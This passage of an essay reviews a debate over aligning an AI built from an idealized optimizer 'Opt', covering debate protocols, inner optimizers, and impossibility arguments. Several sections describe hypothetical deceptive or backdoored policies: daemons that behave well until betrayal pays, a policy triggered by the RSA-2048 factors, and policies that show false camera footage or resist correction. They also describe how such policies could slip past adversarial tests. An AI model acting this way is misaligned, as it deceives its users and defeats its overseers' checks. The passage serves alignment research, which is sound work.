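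They don't discuss Opt, but their protocol removes one obstacle to using it, because Bob follows a fixed procedure and never has to know which subclaims are false. The builders could therefore write Bob into U and use a single call to Opt to find the Alice who wins most often, and an honest Alice with stable arguments always wins.

This would still fall well short of π+. U would need a program that stands in for the human judge, and Opt would exploit any mistakes in that program. U would also have to repeat each debate thousands of times. Otherwise an Alice who lies on a hundred questions and gets caught once in a thousand debates would outscore an honest one who fails to defend just one true answer. Nobody has shown that the knowledge in π can be broken down into stable arguments that people can judge.

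Other researchers have tried to do without the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They instead let a checker question a single untrusted model, which needs only polynomial time to give an honest proof. The method works for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments change, so the checker can test a sample. (They have another method for judgments with a special algebraic structure.)

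*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by resetting the model to a saved state between questions, so that it can't fit its answers to what the checker has already asked. An honest model's work then grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. In a small test with an image classifier in place of the human, the checker typically needed about 76 judgments to check the largest computation, which used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes that the reset doesn't erase.

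### Setting the cost aside

Dai's proposal to look first for any aligned AI, however many calls to Opt it made, was partly a request for details. He had the impression that Christiano believed amplification or debate would work on Opt if the number of calls didn't matter. If so, Dai wrote, someone should describe the design in detail so that others could show that it was aligned or look for flaws. Even if nobody could determine whether the design was aligned, that would be informative, because it would show that people can't yet recognize an aligned AI even when it can make unlimited calls.

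Christiano didn't supply the design. He thought working out something like a fast human imitation was worthwhile but not a top priority, and he doubted that it would share many difficulties with the competitive problem.

Gurkenglas, another commenter, proposed an imitation of this kind. Opt would find a language model that reproduces a human researcher's thinking and runs fast enough to attempt the alignment problem. Opt would also search for a proof that running the model is safe from a "daemon", a program with its own goals that behaves well until it can gain from betrayal. The proposed warning sign is that other programs fitting the same data predict something different from the chosen model. Each program gets a weight that shrinks with its length, and the disagreement counts as a warning if the dissenting programs hold a large share of the total weight.

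Gurkenglas hoped that the goal-directed programs would be too few or too different from one another to outvote the rest. Otherwise, they could all make the same treacherous prediction without triggering the alarm. There might also be no short proof for Opt to find. Even with a proof, the plan would only produce a researcher, who might fail to solve the problem or have the selfish goals that worried Dai.

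Shah, who summarized the post for his Alignment Newsletter, liked it mainly for what it shows about amplification. Amplification alternates between training steps and steps in which a human and the current model work out better answers for the model to learn from, rather than training toward a fixed reward throughout. Comparing this with Opt, which takes no steps, helped Shah see the intuitions behind amplification's design.

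## Searching for misbehaviour, and whether impossibility could be proved

Opt picks a program by its score, and a program can score well while pursuing a goal its builders never chose. Ofer, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that any solution in which Opt returns a program must deal with inner optimizers, which are programs that search for ways to reach some goal. Such a program could be a daemon like the one Gurkenglas worried about, which would score the same as an honest π+ until it could gain from betraying its users.

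Ofer thought this very hard to deal with unless someone could show that the smallest or fastest program for a job never contains an inner optimizer. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) had asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could contain one, and he suspected that such a circuit is safe. If a circuit computes whether predicting well serves its goals, and the answer is "yes", it uses gates for that computation. A circuit with the "yes" built in does the same job with fewer gates. Proving that the smallest circuit is safe is hard because the computation may be so scrambled that no efficient method could find the gates to remove.

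Hubinger gave a conditional argument for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He considered a collection of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them is a learning algorithm, which searches for a policy that fits the data for each task. The learning algorithm has to be small, but the policies it finds don't, and one of them may be deceptive. A commenter doubted that such a collection exists, since a circuit with good policies written in directly would skip the search. Hubinger replied that with enough tasks, writing in the policies takes more gates than learning them. Neither of them proved the point, so builders can't rely on Opt's program being safe just because it is small.

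### Finding the input that triggers it

Christiano's reply to Ofer works no matter what the program contains. Suppose the builders have an automated test for whether a policy behaves badly on a given input. Let x encode an input, and let U run the policy on x and return 1 if the test detects bad behavior and 0 otherwise. One call to Opt then finds a bad input of x's length, if one exists.

An example that Christiano used elsewhere shows how much this adds to ordinary methods. A hypothetical policy behaves well until it sees the two very large primes whose product is the 2,048-bit number RSA-2048, and badly from then on. Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but that no public evidence supported it.

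In adversarial training, the builders train a second model, the adversary, to find inputs on which the policy misbehaves, and then penalize the policy for misbehaving on them. But suppose a policy misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. The adversary might understand this policy perfectly and still fail, because it would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the bad input. The policy would pass every test and then misbehave years later, when somebody published the factors.

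Opt finds the input easily. The policy must be able to recognize the primes, which takes one multiplication, so U runs quickly. If the two primes total 2,048 bits, the search takes 2,048 runs of U, compared with the 2²⁰⁴⁸ that the brute-force loop would need.

For builders without Opt, Christiano suggested letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it, for example "the policy sees the factors of RSA-2048". The builders would have to exclude descriptions such as "the policy kills all humans", since no policy could behave acceptably in that situation. Some descriptions might also be impossible to satisfy. One commenter imagined a policy that waits for a string whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a string very probably exists, but nobody has proved it. For any chosen length, Opt would either find a string that triggers the policy or show that none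 exists.

ARC's work on predicting a network's behavior by analyzing the network itself could provide a check that doesn't require a bad input. An ARC researcher describes a plan to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically and then train the model to lower that estimate. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, to which Christiano contributed, tests several estimation methods on a simple case, the chance that a language model outputs a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word).

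A model with thoroughly scrambled weights could defeat this kind of analysis. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the model during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. That wouldn't help with Opt, which returns a finished program with no training process to watch.

Searching for bad inputs can also take a lot of compute, a problem that Christiano and Ofer didn't discuss. A policy that acts for months may take in far more data than its own code contains. If the policy is a million bits long and its inputs are 100 million bits long (invented figures), one search takes 100 million runs, compared with two million for the benchmark's two calls. The search is competitive only if the inputs that matter are not much longer than the policy.

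### Whether anyone can write the test

Ofer objected that a deceptive policy's behavior depends on whether the builders are able to test it. Christiano didn't think this mattered, because a policy is a fixed program and does the same thing with a given input in a test as it would in the world. Every situation the policy could meet corresponds to some string, and Opt searches all the strings, so he argued that the builders will catch the policy if it would behave badly on any of them.

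This works only if the test detects bad behavior. Ofer asked whether Christiano meant a single program that judges every input correctly, and doubted that anyone could write one. If human researchers had to judge each case instead, Opt couldn't use their judgments, because U has to be a program. Christiano answered that he did hope for a single program. He expected to get it mostly from Opt, either with another call or, more efficiently, by having the original call return a policy with useful extra functions attached.

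The test therefore has the same problem as π+. A test based on how things look to people would pass a policy that shows them false camera footage. To catch that policy, the test must use the information π has and report it accurately.

Christiano accepted the connection. He thought builders who can't tell whether a policy is behaving badly on a particular input would also have trouble writing a good objective for it. If they can solve that problem, he expected they could handle inner optimizers too, though he wasn't certain.

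If the test comes from Opt, it is a program selected for its score, and could itself contain an inner optimizer that passes bad policies on purpose. The builders could check it with another test, but they would need to start with a test they trusted for other reasons.

### Searching for a policy with no bad inputs

Even with a perfect test, Opt can't directly find a safe policy. Buck Shlegeris, the commenter who had called Opt an NP oracle, explained that it can search for inputs on which one given policy behaves badly, but it can't search for a policy that behaves well in the worst case. That would mean finding

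a policy π such that for every input x, π behaves acceptably on x

This problem has the same form as the two-move debate, which puts it in the complexity class Σ2P. To score a single policy, U would have to call Opt to search all the inputs.

Buck's fallback is to get a policy by whatever means, search for a bad input, and refuse to run the policy if there is one. In the worst case, the system does nothing. This is much better than doing something dangerous, but it doesn't compete with the benchmark, and Opt may well keep returning policies that fail.

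The builders could instead alternate between the two searches. They use Opt to find the best policy, then to find an input on which that policy behaves badly. They add that input to a list and search for the best policy that behaves well on everything in the list. They repeat this until Opt can't find a bad input. Programming-language researchers use the same idea, called counterexample-guided synthesis, to write programs automatically.

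Each call is legitimate, but the number of calls may be very large. Suppose the inputs that the model M gives a policy never include a password, so a policy that turns bad on a secret password scores as well as a clean one. Suppose also that there is one such bad policy for each 20-bit password. Each round exposes one password, and Opt can then return a policy with a different one. Reaching the clean policy could take more than a million rounds, and each extra bit doubles that number.

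With better luck, every bad input might rule out half of the remaining policies. The search for a million-bit policy would then take at most about a million rounds, which is still far more than the benchmark's two calls.

Christiano's post doesn't say whether U may call Opt, and the rule against it comes from Buck's comment. If U could call Opt, one outer call could search for a safe policy, but the search would take many more runs. With million-bit policies and million-bit inputs, the outer search runs U a million times, and each run includes an inner search that runs the test a million times. The total is a trillion runs, or 500,000 times the benchmark's two million. This is a polynomial slowdown, the most that Christiano was willing to consider. But the builders of unaligned AI could also nest their calls, so the benchmark might improve too.

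### What a proof of impossibility would be worth

The 2019 discussion produced neither a design that works with Opt nor a proof that none exists. Christiano would welcome such a proof. His goal in alignment research is to find either a method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable or a clear argument that no such method exists, and the toy problem would be good practice for making such an argument.

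Researchers could also learn from an impossibility proof what properties a solution to the real problem must have. If the proof relied on Opt jumping straight to the best policy, for example, they would have a reason to focus on methods that exploit small training steps. Christiano also wanted to see what impossibility results for more realistic AI would be like, if they could be proved. They might be too weak to guide decisions or convince a skeptic.

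Christiano thought that if building an aligned AI from Opt were impossible, this would be only slightly bad news for machine learning, because local search may be easier to align. He considered it less worrying than failure against the slow, brute-force benchmark.

### Impossible for no reason anyone can give

Wei Dai questioned whether a clear argument would be available. He borrowed an analogy from the 2018 paper on debate, which Christiano coauthored. The analogy compares problems that people face to complexity classes, with P standing for what people can check directly. Dai ranks the tasks in alignment roughly as follows.

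| Task | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out | Is this a real flaw? | P |
| Decide whether a design is aligned | Does it have any flaw? | NP or co-NP |
| Design an aligned AI | Is there a design that no flaw defeats? | Σ2P |
| Determine that aligned AI is impossible | Does every design have some flaw? | Π2P |
| Find a clear argument, either that a design is aligned or that none can be | Is there an argument that convinces people? | NP |

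(Co-NP is NP with the answers reversed. A "no" has short evidence, here a flaw, but a "yes" may not.)

Christiano was looking for an argument of the kind in the last row, but the question of whether aligned AI is in fact impossible belongs in the row above it. Every design might have a different flaw, with nothing in common between them. Aligned AI would then be impossible, but we could only find that out by checking the designs one at a time. Dai concluded that it is probably bad news if no design comes with a clear argument that it is aligned, whether or not anyone can prove impossibility.

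Christiano replied that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument for why, though he admitted that "you might just be out of luck". He also doubted that the ranking is much of a guide to difficulty in practice. Both NP and Σ2P contain problems that nobody can solve, so anyone who solves a problem in either class is relying on some special structure in it.

Dai answered with the example of ciphers. Individual researchers find flaws in ciphers, and others can check their work. Nobody can generally prove that a cipher has no flaws, so cryptographers trust it only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Even a "security proof" usually shows only that breaking the cipher is as hard as some other problem, such as factoring, which people have also tried and failed to solve. Designing a fast, secure cipher takes government-sponsored contests involving the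 whole field. Proving aligned AI impossible would be like proving that every cipher above a certain speed is insecure. Dai wrote that nobody knows how to prove anything like this, and that failed attempts to design a fast, secure cipher are very weak evidence that none exists.

Recent discoveries support what Dai wrote about trust in ciphers. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies said that the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers don't have these flaws.

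The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) discusses a separate discovery that does concern some of those newer standards. Anthropic found a quantum attack on certain problems involving lattices, the mathematical structures that several of the standards depend on. The attack would currently take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. But it implies that scaling up the standards would increase their quantum security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

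Years of failed attacks on a cipher can give people too much confidence in it. This matters for alignment if researchers trust a design because nobody has found a flaw in it. But it doesn't settle the dispute with Christiano about whether impossible problems tend to have findable explanations, because a newly discovered weakness in one cipher is little evidence about whether every possible cipher has one.

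### Looking for failures by hand

In 2021 Christiano described a research method that resembles the two alternating searches, except that people do the searching instead of Opt. He thinks of an algorithm for alignment, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives its users and resists correction, or one that can't compete. If he finds such a story, he looks for a new algorithm. A commenter noted that this is the counterexample-guided method applied to the question "is there a proposal that is safe in every plausible world?"

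Christiano fills in a story's details to find out whether it is consistent. In one story, an AI predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom, so people who understand its model still can't tell what the model implies about anything they care about. He noticed that this was inconsistent, since a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that includes itself. He kept the story because he found that the problem remained if the AI used a less detailed model that was still foreign to people.

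The method could need as many rounds as the password example if each story ruled out only one algorithm, so Christiano tries to find stories that rule out a whole class. If every algorithm fails and he can't think of a new one, he tries to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible. He counts a good explanation as a second kind of success. He put the chance of finding a strategy that seems to work at 25 to 50 percent.

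Christiano's optimism rested partly on the history of mathematics and theoretical computer science, where he thought people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He acknowledged P versus NP as a possible exception, but even there researchers have learned why a proof is hard to find. He also recognized that alignment is a much less precise problem than the ones in those fields.

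A commenter asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography hadn't made him much more pessimistic. He said he wasn't sure. In his experience, theorists can easily describe possible attacks on practical systems, and the systems fail because people don't give security enough priority. He added that studying concrete cases of subtle mistakes might change his mind. He also doubted the comparison, because a cipher has to withstand adversaries who already exist, while alignment is more about not creating an adversary.

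The weaknesses announced in 2026 are a harder case for the first part of this answer. Theorists had always known that the mathematics behind a cipher might have a weakness, but they didn't know where to look for it.

ARC has since adopted a broader version of the belief that there is a reason when something is impossible. Under its No-Coincidence Principle, whenever a mathematical object does something that a rough estimate would make extremely unlikely, there is a structural explanation. If this carried over to alignment, and a rough estimate suggested that some designs should work, it would be surprising if they all failed for unrelated reasons. But an ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate. The researcher says that continued failure to find an example would be "a huge red flag".

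### A barrier result for a different problem

Researchers have proved limits on some formal versions of alignment. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as reaching agreement. A human and an AI start with different beliefs about a task that could be in any of D states. They exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates of some quantity they care about differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that they can do this with a number of messages on the order of

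D + 1/(ε²δ²)

If it takes 100 bits to describe the state of the task, D is 2¹⁰⁰, so this guarantee is useless in practice. The dependence on D arises because the two participants start with different beliefs. Scott Aaronson had shown earlier that if they start with the same beliefs, the number of messages needn't depend on D. Having many objectives or many participants increases the resources required, and Nayebi proves that no protocol can avoid needing exponential resources when there are exponentially many of either. These results assume perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power. Limited computing power and noisy messages make the required resources grow exponentially faster.

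The theorem doesn't show that aligning Opt is impossible. Nayebi counts the messages needed for agreement, while Christiano counts the computation needed to match an unaligned AI built with the same optimizer. Nayebi's framework has no such benchmark and no search that might return a treacherous program. Christiano also asks for less agreement than the framework requires when there are many objectives, since π+ only has to know enough about people's preferences to remain correctable. Nayebi's later work targets correctability for a similar reason, because it involves only a few objectives and so avoids the many messages needed to agree on a long list of human values.
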